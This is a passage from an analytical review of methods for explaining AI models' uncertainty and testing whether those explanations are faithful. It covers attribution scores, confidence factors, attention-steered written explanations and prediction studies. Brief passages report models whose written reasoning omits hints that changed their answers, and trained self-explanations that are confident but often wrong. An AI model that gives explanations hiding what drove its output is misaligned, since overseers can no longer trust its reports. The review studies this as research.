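The email lowers entropy by 0.10 if it comes first and raises it by 0.55 if it comes after the invoice, so its share is the average, +0.225. The invoice's share is the average of −0.70 and −0.05, or −0.375. The two shares add up to −0.15, the full change in entropy from 1.05 to 0.90. The method correctly identifies the email as the source of doubt, but the handler would see only "email: +0.225", not that the email conflicts with the invoice. The number of feature combinations also doubles with each added feature, reaching about a million with 20.

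*Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) proposes a method that needs less computation. Its uncertainty score combines the errors made in reconstructing each feature of a patient's record, so each feature's error is also its contribution to the score. A second version multiplies each error by the feature's importance to the prediction. If three features have errors of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the first version attributes most of the uncertainty to the second feature. If their importance is 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the products are 0.05, 0.06 and 0.12, and the third feature contributes the most. These explanations are faithful by construction, because the score consists of the same numbers. But reconstruction errors measure how unusual a patient is, so a common set of symptoms that fits two diseases equally well might produce hardly any error.

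*No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) evaluates a third approach, in which engineers train several versions of a model and explain each version's prediction separately. A feature counts as a source of uncertainty if its importance varies between the explanations. The three methods measure effect on entropy, unfamiliarity and disagreement between models, so the same feature could contribute a lot to the uncertainty by one method and nothing by another. An overseer who reads that the boiler's age "causes" the uncertainty would need to know which of these was measured.

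Two further studies support Antorán and colleagues' advice to explain a model's uncertainty first when it is high. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) added columns of pure noise to several datasets and measured how much of each verdict explanation pointed to the noise. The explanations pointed mostly to the real features when epistemic uncertainty was low, but substantially more to the noise when it was high. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) recommends withholding the verdict explanation in such cases and simply telling the user that the model lacks training. That would warn a claims handler not to rely on the answer, but it wouldn't tell her which part of the claim was unfamiliar.

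### Building confidence from separate parts

All these methods start from a finished uncertainty score and work backwards. Another approach first measures what might go wrong, then builds the confidence report from those measurements. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) does this for autonomous vehicles and robots, whose supervisors may have to decide whether to send them on a job. In the paper's running example, a driverless truck delivers doughnuts through a road network while a motorcycle gang tries to intercept it. The truck's software has a model of how the truck and the gang move, a set of rewards for good and bad outcomes, and a solver, an algorithm that searches for a good plan.

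Their framework is called Factorized Machine Self-Confidence. An earlier account, *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* (2018), describes self-confidence as a traceable function of five factors.

| Factor | What it measures | How to compute it |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome assessment | Whether the plan is likely to end well enough | Simulate the job many times and weigh gains against shortfalls |
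| Solver quality | Whether the plan is good by the standards of a better solver | Compare its simulated results with those predicted for a slower, trusted solver |
| Model and data validity | Whether the software's model matches the real world | Proposal: test how well the model accounts for records of actual runs |
| Alignment with user intent | Whether the software is pursuing what the user wants | Proposal: compare its rewards with the user's preferences; no method yet for finding goals it has missed |
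| Historical performance | What past experience suggests | Proposal: learn from similar jobs, including those of other vehicles |

Israelsen and colleagues work out only the first two in detail. For outcome assessment, the supervisor sets the lowest acceptable result. The software then simulates the job and calculates U, the average amount by which results exceed that standard (counting zero when they don't), and L, the average amount by which they fall short. The factor is

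(U − L)/(U + L),

which runs from −1 to 1. Suppose that a job ends 25 points above the standard half the time and 5 points below it the other half. Then U is 12.5, L is 2.5 and the factor is 0.67. The single number still hides a lot. A job with a 99% chance of a 1-point gain and a 1% chance of a 19.8-point loss also gets 0.67, and a supervisor might feel quite differently about it.

The software measures solver quality by comparing the spread of results under the truck's own solver with the spread expected from the trusted one. The factor reflects which solver does better and how large the difference is relative to the rewards at stake. It runs from 0 to 2, where 1 means the two are equally good. Because the trusted solver is too slow to run on the truck, Israelsen and colleagues trained neural networks on 341 random road networks to predict the trusted solver's performance. In a separate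 test that compared solvers directly, looking nine moves ahead was enough for a map with 13 intersections. On a map with 45, solvers that looked seven or ten moves ahead did far worse than one that looked 25 ahead.

The benefit of separate factors is clearest when a plan fails for an unexpected reason. In one simulation, the map had plenty of escape routes, but the solver stopped before finding a good plan. Every simulated run ended below the standard, so the outcome assessment was −1. A supervisor who saw only that score would probably conclude that the roads were too dangerous and cancel the delivery. A report on the solver could show her that the plan was unfinished and that more computing time might help. In the ConfuseBench experiment, language models often failed to distinguish between such causes.

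Israelsen and colleagues also describe an experiment in which 255 people recruited online decided whether to authorise deliveries. Those who received reports on both outcome and solver quality performed significantly better than those who received one report or none. This suggests that a short breakdown can be useful even without prose.

But the factors depend on one another. A good outcome assessment means little if the solver is poor, and neither can be trusted if the model of the world is wrong. Most of the data come from simulations within that model, so if the gang starts setting ambushes that the model doesn't allow for, the truck's confidence score will be too high. Checking the model against reality requires records of earlier runs, which don't exist before the first trip on a new road network. Israelsen and colleagues therefore want developers to compare predicted success rates with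 actual ones, as they would for any other confidence score.

### Confidence from similar cases

Past results can also serve as the confidence score itself. Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues argue in *ICM* that ordinary probability outputs are a poor basis for trust, because some models don't produce them and unrepresentative training data can distort them. In *The design and validation of an intuitive confidence measure*, they propose a second model that predicts whether a given decision by the first is correct. The second model uses lazy learning, meaning it consults stored cases when needed instead of training in advance. Van der Waa, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues (2020) develop the idea into a general framework in *Interpretable confidence measures for decision support systems*.

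In the simplest version, the insurer would retrieve the 20 past claims most similar to the new one and count how many the system had classified correctly. If it had classified 12 correctly, the message could read, "60%, because the system was right about 12 of the 20 most similar claims." The handler could then open the eight it got wrong and might notice that seven involved earlier reports of damp. The reason given is how the score was calculated, so it cannot be a false explanation of the score.

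The score is only as reliable as the comparison, though. With 20 cases, the system's true success rate on such claims could easily be 50% or 70%. A larger sample would narrow that range but include less similar claims. Someone also has to decide what counts as similar, and a measure that ignored the date would keep matching new claims to ones from before the insurer rewrote its leak exclusion. Finally, the insurer has to know which old decisions were right, and sometimes it won't.

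### Accurate explanations of a wrong score

A counterfactual shows what would change a confidence score, but not whether the score is right. Suppose the invented model gives an 80% probability that someone who works 34 hours a week earns more than $50,000, when only 60% of such people do. The explanation that the probability falls to 60% at 24 hours would still describe the model accurately, but it wouldn't show that the model was overconfident. Le and colleagues' formula has no term for the truth, so a badly calibrated model gets explanations that are just as clear as a well-calibrated model's. Antorán and colleagues' test does compare explanations with the truth, but only in a simulation where the truth is known.

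People can also mistake counterfactuals for claims about cause and effect. Antorán and colleagues state that theirs make no causal assumptions. If changing "service worker" to "manager" in a table lowers a model's confidence that someone has a low income, that shows how the model responds to the entry, but a real promotion might have a different effect. Similarly, a message that confidence would be 95% without the January email tells the claims handler which document affected the system's confidence. She still has to find out from the tenant or the plumber whether the burst pipe had been leaking since January.

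## Written explanations of uncertainty and tests of their faithfulness

Computed explanations come as changed inputs, shares of entropy or separate scores, but a claims handler would probably find a sentence such as "two documents conflict" easier to use. A language model can write that sentence, although the conflict it names may not be what lowered its confidence. Sun and colleagues combine the two approaches for fact-checking. Their method first computes which parts of the texts the model connected, then has the model write an explanation around them. They describe it as the first method to explain a model's uncertainty in words by pointing to conflicts and agreements in the evidence. (Li and Huai (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models*, work on the reverse problem of how much confidence to place in an explanation.)

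### From entropy to a written explanation

The model receives a claim and two passages of evidence, and classifies the evidence as supporting the claim, refuting it or neutral. In the insurance case, the claim could be "A sudden escape of water caused the damage", and the evidence the plumber's invoice and the tenant's email. The method first computes the entropy of the three verdicts from the model's logits.

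The next stage identifies words that the model connected. Language models contain many attention heads, which set how much the processing of each token draws on every other token. The method takes the head in the final layer that matters most for the verdict and extracts its weights between the claim and each passage, and between the two passages. It averages the weights in both directions, so 0.04 one way and 0.02 the other become 0.03. The Louvain algorithm, a standard procedure for finding communities in networks, then groups tokens that have strong links to each other and weak links to the rest. Neighbouring tokens in a group form a span, and the method pairs spans from different texts. It might pair "sudden escape" in the claim with "damp in January" in the email.

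GPT-4o then reads all the texts and labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated. The three pairs with the highest average weights go into a prompt that instructs the original model to give a verdict and explain how the pairs affect its confidence.

A second version adds attention steering. While the model writes, the software multiplies the weight on every token outside the chosen spans by 0.01 in 100 of the attention heads, then rescales the weights so they still add up to 1. A head that had 20% of its weight on the chosen spans would then have about 96% there. Sun and colleagues picked the 100 heads by switching off each head in turn on 300 examples and measuring how much the entropy changed. The whole procedure adds about two seconds to a 15-second run, but it needs access to the model's internal workings, so the insurer couldn't use it with a closed model.

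The explanation is less closely tied to the uncertainty than the method's design implies. The method chooses pairs by their importance to the verdict and uses entropy only to choose which heads to steer. The prompt doesn't include the entropy score. The labels come from GPT-4o, which may mark a conflict where the original model detected none.

Sun and colleagues also checked 150 pairs by hand. In 35 of them, at least one span was incomplete or vague, such as "D" for "vitamin D". GPT-4o labelled 129 of the 150 correctly (86%), and 13 of the 21 mislabelled pairs appeared in the written explanations.

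### Testing explanations by inserting words

To test whether the explanations reflect the model's uncertainty, Sun and colleagues adapted a test that Pepa Atanasova and colleagues introduced in 2023 for explanations of verdicts. The original test inserts a word into the input and, if the verdict changes, checks whether the new explanation mentions the word. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Probabilities Also Matter* that a model could get a perfect score by repeating its whole input as the explanation. The original test also counts a shift in probability from 49% to 51% because it flips the verdict, but ignores a much larger shift from 1% to 49% that doesn't.

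Siegel and colleagues proposed the Correlational Counterfactual Test (CCT). It measures how much inserting a word into the input changes the model's probabilities, then correlates that change with whether the explanation mentions the word. A model can score well only by mentioning influential words more often than less influential ones.

Sun's version, Entropy-CCT, replaces the movement in probabilities with the absolute change in entropy. If an insertion changes the three probabilities from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the verdict flips and the CCT measures a movement of 0.3. The entropy stays at 0.90, so Entropy-CCT measures no change. That is appropriate for an explanation of uncertainty, because the model's uncertainty has not changed.

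Take four invented insertions into the claims file.

| Inserted word | Change in entropy | Does the explanation mention it? |
|---|---|---|
| "alleged" | 0.30 | Yes |
| "slight" | 0.20 | Yes |
| "quickly" | 0.10 | No |
| "blue" | 0.00 | No |

The score is

r = (M − N)/s × √(pq),

where M and N are the mean changes for mentioned and unmentioned words, s is the standard deviation of all the changes, and p and q are the shares of words in the two groups. Here M is 0.25, N is 0.05, s is 0.112 and both shares are one half, so r is 0.20/0.112 × 0.5, or about 0.89. If the explanation had mentioned "alleged" and "blue" instead, both means would be 0.15 and the score would be 0.

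The test uses absolute changes, so it doesn't measure their direction. An explanation that lists "alleged" as a cause of doubt would get the same score whether the word lowered the model's confidence or raised it by the same amount.

### Small correlations

Sun and colleagues ran the test on 600 claims from each of two datasets. HealthVer matches health claims with extracts from scientific abstracts, and DRUID matches claims in circulation with longer passages from the web. They made 12 random insertions per claim, which gave 7,200 observations per dataset. For comparison, they also used a plain prompt telling the model to find the three most influential pairs itself and explain how they affected its confidence.

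| Dataset and model | Plain prompt | Prompt with extracted pairs | Extracted pairs and steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthVer, Qwen2.5-14B | −0.028 | 0.006 | 0.033 |
| HealthVer, OLMo-2-13B | −0.100 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| HealthVer, Gemma-2-9B | −0.105 | 0.007 | 0.021 |
| DRUID, Qwen2.5-14B | −0.080 | 0.089 | 0.102 |
| DRUID, OLMo-2-13B | −0.130 | 0.014 | 0.099 |
| DRUID, Gemma-2-9B | −0.120 | 0.043 | 0.098 |

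With the plain prompt, all three models tended to mention the words that mattered less, so simply asking a model why it is unsure may produce a misleading explanation. Sun's method reversed this tendency in every case, and steering improved the scores further.

Even so, the best score, 0.102, is very small. Its square is about 0.01, so whether an explanation mentions a word accounts for only about 1% of the variation in how much the word changed the entropy. If half of the inserted words were influential and the explanations mentioned half of all the inserted words, a correlation of 0.102 would mean that they mentioned about 55% of the influential words and 45% of the others.

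Sun and colleagues calculate that four of the six scores for the steered version are statistically significant, but they treat all 7,200 insertions as independent even though each claim supplied 12 of them. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, avoided this problem by resampling whole examples when they tested verdict explanations from 75 models. The scores near 0.10 are so far above the threshold that they would probably remain significant with the same correction, but the score of 0.033 might not.

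The 2025 study also found that the correlation can be low even when explanations are informative, because randomly inserted adjectives and adverbs rarely affect a model's verdict. In one dataset, only 1.4% of them changed the verdict of a large Qwen model. Suppose that explanations mention 60% of influential words and 30% of the rest. The correlation is 0.30 if half of the inserted words are influential, but 0.06 if only one in 100 is, although the explanations are equally informative. Sun's scores may therefore be small partly because of the insertions. The rarity of influential words can't explain the negative scores, though, since explanations that mentioned words at random would average 0.

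Siegel and colleagues suggest a measure that doesn't depend on how rare influential words are. They ask a model for explanations of several lengths, find how often each mentions influential and uninfluential words, and summarise the results as an area under the curve (AUC). Larger models scored better than smaller ones from the same family. Researchers could adapt the measure to uncertainty by counting a word as influential when it changes the entropy by more than a set amount.

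The choice of model also made a large difference in Sun and colleagues' tests. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model, scored 0.12 on HealthVer with the plain prompt, higher than anything in the table, and 0.18 with the full method of pairs and steering. Giving Qwen three passages of evidence per claim instead of two raised its scores to 0.08 with the plain prompt and 0.13 with the full method. In both experiments, the full method added 0.05 or 0.06 to the plain prompt's score, about the same as for Qwen with two passages. All the models that wrote explanations were small, with 9 to 15 billion parameters, so leading models of late 2026 may score differently.

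### Did the explanations use the extracted pairs?

If the extracted pairs tie an explanation to the model's internal workings, the explanation should mention those pairs and little else. Sun and colleagues measured span coverage, the share of supplied pairs that an explanation mentions. In the main experiments it was at most 0.44, or between one and two of the three pairs, and OLMo without steering covered only 0.08 to 0.10. Where coverage was 0.44, the model had added slightly more than half of the pairs its explanations mentioned. The reasoning model covered more of the supplied pairs (0.67) but also added more of its own. A handler reading the explanation couldn't tell the supplied pairs from the added ones.

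Another automatic test used a separate model to judge whether each explanation implied the verdict. The share that did was 0.53 to 0.74 with the plain prompt and 0.68 to 0.85 with steering. Sun and colleagues treat a higher share as better because it means the explanation is consistent with the verdict. But this is an odd goal for an explanation of uncertainty. "The invoice and the email conflict", for example, is a good reason for doubt because it doesn't imply that the claim is covered. A method could score higher on this test by explaining the verdict instead of the uncertainty.

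### Mentioning a word and giving it as a reason

Entropy-CCT treats any word an explanation mentions as one the explanation presents as important. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge that their original test doesn't account for how an explanation uses the word, so an illogical explanation can score well if it contains the right words. An explanation that copies out "the alleged burst" in passing gets full credit for the inserted word "alleged". The test also misses synonyms, so an explanation that discusses the "supposed" burst gets no credit.

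A reason can also affect the answer without appearing in the text. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) studied this by giving models hints, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours a particular answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, the written reasoning failed to mention the hint at least 80% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava argue that such reasoning, which many researchers would call unfaithful, may only be incomplete, because a short text can't include everything that influenced a model. In some of these cases, replacing the reasoning with dots changed the answer, so the reasoning had affected it.

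They also sampled the reasoning 16 times per case. At least one of the 16 samples mentioned the professor in nearly 90% of cases for Gemma 3 4B, but in fewer than 50% for the other two models. Extra samples made little difference when the hint was in the metadata or was a pattern of black squares beside the right answers. Omission therefore doesn't prove that an explanation is false. But an overseer usually reads one explanation, and if it leaves out the tenant's email, she won't call the tenant, even if another sample would have mentioned it.

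Entropy-CCT is also poorly matched to Sun's method, because the method is supposed to identify conflicts between documents, while the test inserts stray adjectives and adverbs. An explanation could perfectly describe the conflict between the invoice and the email and have no reason to mention an inserted "quickly". A more direct test would be to remove the conflicting passage and measure the change in entropy, but Sun and colleagues didn't try it.

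Other research gives more reason not to depend on one test. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, trained three models to do better on one faithfulness test at a time, then tried them on others. Among four tests that alter a model's written reasoning, training for one improved the result on another in 96 of 144 comparisons. In the other third, the model improved on the test it was trained for but not on the other. These tests concerned reasoning about answers and did not include Entropy-CCT.

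Researchers can also check whether faithfulness tests work. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) uses edited models to create explanations known to be faithful or unfaithful, then checks which ones each test scores higher. If a model answers that Rihanna is not a researcher because it has stored the fact that she is a singer, a good test should score an explanation that cites her singing above one that cites her album sales. A similar check of Entropy-CCT would require models in which researchers had introduced the cause of the uncertainty themselves.

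### What people preferred

Faithfulness tests don't measure whether people find an explanation convincing or useful. Sun and colleagues asked 12 people recruited online to rank explanations for 40 claims. Each person saw 10 claims with the evidence, Qwen's verdict, its certainty as a number and three explanations in random order. This gave 120 sets of rankings, three for each claim. The table shows the mean ranks, where lower is better.

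| Criterion | Plain prompt | Extracted pairs | Extracted pairs and steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 2.03 | 1.89 | 1.87 |
| Consistency with the texts | 1.88 | 1.78 | 1.82 |
| Lack of redundancy | 2.05 | 1.91 | 1.83 |
| Coverage of important points | 1.97 | 1.78 | 1.76 |
| Overall quality | 1.97 | 1.91 | 1.93 |

Both versions of Sun's method did better than the plain prompt on every criterion, but the differences are small. Sun and colleagues also report that participants ranked an explanation from their method first 68% to 76% of the time, depending on the criterion, with 68% for overall quality. Random rankings would have produced a figure of 67%, because two of the three explanations came from their method.

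The participants didn't agree much with each other either. Sun and colleagues describe the agreement as moderate to low. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), 18 of the 20 values they report were below 0.16. They attribute the low agreement to the difficulty of the task and differences in how people read the texts.

The steered version had the highest faithfulness scores, but the version without steering ranked slightly higher for overall quality. Sun and colleagues interpret this as a mild trade-off between faithfulness and plausibility. Steering keeps the text close to the extracted spans, and an explanation built around fragments such as "D" or "is not" may read badly. Without steering, the model can add points that people consider important but the extraction missed.

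This explanation is reasonable, but the ranking study is weak evidence for it. The gap in overall quality was 0.017 of a rank, or about two places over all 120 rankings, and the steered version was slightly ahead on three of the other four criteria. It ranked higher for overall quality on DRUID (mean rank 1.82 against 1.90) and lower only on HealthVer (2.03 against 1.92). Jingyi Sun's doctoral thesis of July 2026, which reprints the paper, says people rated the version without steering more helpful, but in the paper the steered version has a slightly better mean rank for helpfulness.

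There is better reason to expect a general trade-off between how much people like an explanation and how faithful it is. People who rank explanations can't see what drove the model, so they can rank an invented reason above a true one if it reads well. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) reports a related tension in highlighted pairs of spans. These pairs agreed well with the passages human annotators had marked, but removing them reduced the model's confidence less than removing other kinds of highlights did. A developer who chose between explanation methods by asking people which they liked could end up with a less faithful one. Rankings also don't measure whether an explanation leads to better decisions. A later experiment with 208 people tested this using explanations from Sun's method.

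### Doubt that comes from outside the documents

Sun's method can explain uncertainty only through relations between the texts it receives. Sun and colleagues list several causes it misses, including insufficient evidence, gaps in the model's knowledge, and conflicts between the documents and what the model learned in training. All three could arise with a claims file. The file may contain nothing about where the January damp came from, the model's training may not have covered how quickly a slow leak marks a wall, or the model may have learned an old version of the leak exclusion that contradicts the one in the file.

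Because the prompt always asks about three pairs of spans, the model will probably write about the documents even when something else is causing its uncertainty. If the file lacks a survey of the pipes, no pair of spans can show that. The handler might instead read about a minor difference between two dates and spend her time resolving it.

*The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* matches three causes of uncertainty to remedies. An ambiguous question can be clarified, missing knowledge can be addressed with a search or more data, and randomness in word choice can be addressed by changing the sampling settings. An explanation limited to conflicts can't direct an overseer to missing knowledge or randomness, and it may miss ambiguity that is in the question rather than the evidence.

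The entropy score may reflect missing information even though the explanation can't describe it. *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (2026) tested models on questions with increasing amounts of context removed. The entropy of repeated answers rose as more was removed, but the share of runs that gave the most common answer stayed high even when accuracy fell sharply. This supports entropy as a measure of uncertainty, although Sun and colleagues compute theirs from a single run. If a file is incomplete, the handler could get a score that correctly indicates uncertainty, with an explanation that attributes it to a conflict instead of the missing information.

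Another experiment in Sun's thesis casts doubt on the extraction stage as well. Sun tested whether several methods meant to highlight the words that influenced a model could identify the passage from which the model had taken its answer. Highlights based on attention were of little use. Every method was also sensitive to the passage's position and the length of the context, which would matter for a long claims file. The result doesn't transfer directly to Sun's fact-checking method, which uses attention differently, to link spans across texts.

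The thesis proposes that future explanations should state whether the model relied on the documents or on what it learned in training, and how any conflict between the two affected its uncertainty. Researchers would first have to find internal signals that distinguish the two sources, then check that changing those signals changes the model's answer. The insurer's handler might then see a message such as "The policy in the file excludes leaks of more than 14 days, but the model's training data suggested 30," and could settle the doubt by reading the policy.

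## Tests of whether explanations help people predict a model

People's rankings of explanations, like those collected for Sun's method, show which ones they like, but not whether they learned anything about the model. Forward simulation tests this more directly by having someone study explanations of a model's behaviour and then predict what the model will do on a new case. For example, the insurer could show its handler some past claims with the system's confidence and the reasons for it, then ask her whether the system will be confident about a new claim. The insurer can check her prediction by running the system on that claim. Invented reasons shouldn't help her much, even if they read well.

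Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed the test in 2017, along with a variant called counterfactual simulation, in which the new case is an altered version of the one explained. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, listed four requirements for a fair version. The test cases must differ from the explained ones, because an explanation often reveals the output it explains. A baseline condition must show people the same examples without explanations. The test must include enough cases that the model gets wrong, or people can predict its outputs by working out the true answers. Participants must also answer every question, or a method that explains only a few cases well can look too good.

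Hase and Bansal tested five ways of explaining a model's verdicts on 32 undergraduates and found only two clear benefits. Listing the most influential features and their weights raised participants' accuracy in predicting the model by 11 percentage points on income data. Comparing each case with a similar known example raised it by about 10 points in counterfactual tests. Participants gave some of their highest quality ratings to a combination of several methods, but it produced no clear improvement, and ratings generally didn't predict how much an explanation helped. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants could edit texts and watch the model's predictions and explanations change, yet they later predicted its output only slightly better than chance. Explanations didn't improve their predictions, even for simple linear models.

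### Predicting when a model will be certain

Antorán and colleagues used forward simulation to test explanations of uncertainty. Their participants were four groups of ten graduate students in machine learning. Each of the 18 questions showed a record the model was uncertain about, a similar record it was certain about, and a third record. Participants had to say whether the model would be certain about the third. Half of the questions were about law students' performance and half were about reoffending.

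In one question about reoffending, the model was uncertain about a young man with one prior conviction and certain about a young man with none. The third man also had none and differed from the second only in race. Someone who compared the first two might conclude that the conviction caused the model's uncertainty and that the model would be certain about the third man.

The groups differed only in the source of the record the model was certain about. For one group, Antorán's method generated it by searching for a realistic change that lowered the model's uncertainty. For the others, it was a similar real record picked by a person, a random draw, or the result of sensitivity analysis.

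| Source of the certain record | All 18 questions | 10 questions where the model was certain | 8 questions where it was uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antorán's method | 82% | 71% | 96% |
| Human choice | 62% | 38% | 93% |
| Random draw | 62% | 31% | 100% |
| Sensitivity analysis | 53% | 21% | 93% |

Nearly all of the advantage came from cases where the model was certain. Antorán and colleagues suggest that the way they built the questions explains this. A volunteer had matched each test record with a similar uncertain one, which helped every group when the right answer was "uncertain". Participants in the other three groups also tended to give that answer when it was wrong. Sensitivity analysis did worse than a random example, which fits the concern that following derivatives leads to unrealistic inputs.

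Antorán and colleagues report p-values of about 0.00002 or lower for the comparisons between their method and the other three. Their tests assume independent observations. They acknowledge that this assumption may not hold, but argue that such low values still justify confidence in the result. The p-values themselves depend on the assumption, however, which weakens that argument. A rank test that compares ten people with ten others can't give a value much below 0.00001, and the lowest they report is 0.0000000026, so they must have treated each person's 18 answers as separate observations. A 20-point gap is still large, but how convincing it is depends on how much people within each group differed.

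The design is useful for comparing reasons with scores because every group saw one record labelled certain and one labelled uncertain. The extra accuracy therefore came from a well-chosen contrast, and can't have come simply from telling people how confident the model was.

A smaller study with images comes closer to comparing a confidence label alone with a label plus an explanation. Antorán and colleagues took a set of handwritten digits and removed 520 sevens that had a crossbar or resembled those that did. They did the same for fours with closed tops. A model trained on the remaining digits was uncertain about those shapes. Five graduate students saw sample digits with labels showing whether the model was uncertain, and correctly predicted its certainty on 67% of new digits. Five others also saw how each uncertain digit would have to change for the model to become certain, and got 88%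 right. This is only a promising result because each group had just five people.

### Reading confidence from tables and graphs

Le and colleagues recruited 180 people online for a larger study. Half worked with a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, and half with one that predicted whether an employee would leave a company. For each model, 30 people saw counterfactual explanations of confidence in a table, 30 saw a graph of how confidence varied with one feature, and 30 were in a control group.

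Each of the ten questions described three people for whom the model made the same prediction, and asked which of the three predictions it was most confident about. A right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost two, and "I don't have enough information to decide" scored zero. Answering therefore raised a participant's expected score only if they were more than two-thirds sure, and a random guess lost one point on average.

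Both kinds of explanation improved scores on these questions, which Le and colleagues used to measure understanding. Participants also rated their trust in the model. *Improving Model Understanding and Trust with Counterfactual Explanations of Model Confidence* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2022), an earlier account of the study, gives the size of each effect as a rank correlation, *r*. If every person who saw explanations is paired with every person in the control group, *r* is the share of pairs in which the person who saw explanations scored higher, minus the share in which the person in the control group did.

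| Effect compared with control group | Income, table | Income, graph | Employees, table | Employees, graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Trust | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.43 |

The effects on understanding are large, and tables and graphs didn't differ significantly. The evidence on trust is less secure. Le and colleagues report a p-value below 0.001 for the smallest trust effect (*r* = 0.21), but an effect of that size between two groups of 30 would normally give a p-value of about 0.16. The trust scale had eight items, so the test may have treated each person's eight ratings as separate observations.

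A bigger problem with the comparison is that the control group received no information about confidence. Le and colleagues' explanation for the 63-year-old service worker gives the model's confidence for three occupations, and their sample question asks about three people who differ only in which of those occupations they have. Anyone with the explanation could nearly read off the answer. The control group saw only the three people's details and the predicted class, so it had to guess how the model treated each occupation. The study therefore shows that information about confidence helps people predict confidence, but not that reasons help more than scores. Testing that would require a control group that saw confidence scores for some ordinary cases, much like the baseline Hase and Bansal recommend.

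The participants' written comments show how people misread this kind of explanation. Le and colleagues analysed 1,112 of them. The employee data used numbers for some categories, such as job level, and many people assumed that confidence rose or fell steadily with the number. One wrote that a higher job level meant higher confidence, but confidence peaked at level 2. This assumption accounted for 39 of the 41 errors about categories among people who saw tables, and 21 of 27 among those who saw graphs. It never occurred with the income data, where the categories had names.

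In the income study, participants' most common error with quantities such as working hours was to reverse the trend. Some instead picked the value closest to the one in the explanation. In one question, the model was more confident that an employee would leave when the daily pay rate was lower, and the choices were 200, 201 and 247. One participant picked 247 because it was closest to the 400 in the explanation. Others declined to answer because the explanation was about a sales representative and the question was about a laboratory technician, or because the values were outside the graph's range.

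That caution was unnecessary with Le and colleagues' simple model, in which the same trend held for everyone, but it would often be sensible with a more complicated one. For example, a claims handler who learns that a model's confidence falls with the age of the boiler can't assume that this also applies to claims about storm damage.

### Predicting language models from their own explanations

The models in those studies worked from fixed inputs. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar test to 18 language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and used other language models in place of human participants.

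Each model classified a case, for example by deciding whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Five predictor models then guessed how that model would classify a similar case, first from the original case and answer alone, and then with the explanation too. Most of the 7,000 pairs of cases came from existing datasets on health, income, marketing and employment (the employment records were synthetic), and the two cases in each of these pairs differed in at most two features. The remaining pairs were dilemmas about self-driving cars.

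The main measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers,

G = (A₁ − A₀)/(1 − A₀),

where A₀ is the predictors' accuracy without the explanation and A₁ is their accuracy with it. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%. That is 9.6 of a possible 27.5 points, so G is 35%. All 18 models' explanations helped on average, with values of G from 11% to 37%.

Results varied widely around the averages. G was 43% for predictions of diabetes but only 6% for the driving dilemmas, where explanations from all four Gemma 3 models made the predictors less accurate. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let the car continue and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, explaining that it was avoiding active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve and kill the men. In roughly 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors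 were wrong after reading the explanation. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading, although the count includes cases that the predictors would have got wrong without the explanation.

An explanation might help without drawing on any self-knowledge, since a plausible account of how anyone would diagnose heart disease is also informative. Mayne and colleagues tested this by swapping in explanations from other models that had given the same answer. G was higher with a model's own explanations in every family, but only by 2 to 4 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, it was 35.9% with the model's own explanations and 31.7% with borrowed ones. This is some evidence that models have privileged access to their reasons, but explanations from models without that access provided around nine-tenths of the benefit.

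Other studies suggest that the gains depend on the task and on who is predicting. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that explanations helped both people and language models predict answers to altered general-knowledge questions. The average gain was about 31 percentage points when a weaker model was predicting and 15 for a stronger one, which already did better without explanations. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) examined mistakes and unusual behaviour in response to open-ended prompts. Ordinary explanations from two Qwen models did not help any of the five predictors, the strongest of which was Claude Opus 4.8. Training the models to explain themselves helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the new explanations were specific and confident but often wrong.

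### Confidence that tracks the explanation

Mayne and colleagues also asked the models to rate their confidence in each answer as high, medium or low. The table combines the results for all 18 models.

| Stated confidence | Predictors' gain from the explanation | Share of the model's answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| High | 11.9 points | 57% |
| Medium | 10.2 points | 58% |
| Low | 4.5 points | 68% |

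Stated confidence therefore indicated how faithful the explanation was by this measure, but not whether the answer was right. If anything, the low-confidence answers were more accurate. All eight proprietary models had larger gains at high confidence than at medium, while results for the open models were mixed.

The finding on accuracy is tentative because low ratings made up only about 2% of the data, and pooling models and datasets of different difficulty could hide a useful signal within some of them. Still, confidence could be linked to faithfulness without being linked to accuracy. A model may be confident because it is applying a simple rule, such as "executives earn more than $50,000". Such a rule is easy to explain and easy for someone else to apply, but it can still be wrong.

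These explanations were about verdicts, and the predictors had to guess verdicts rather than levels of confidence. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't assess an explanation that expresses uncertainty. In one dilemma, for example, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was choosing arbitrarily. Checking that would require running the model many times to see whether its choice varied, and they suggest this as an extension. The same approach could test messages like the one about the tenant's email, by asking whether readers can predict how the system's confidence changes when the email is missing.

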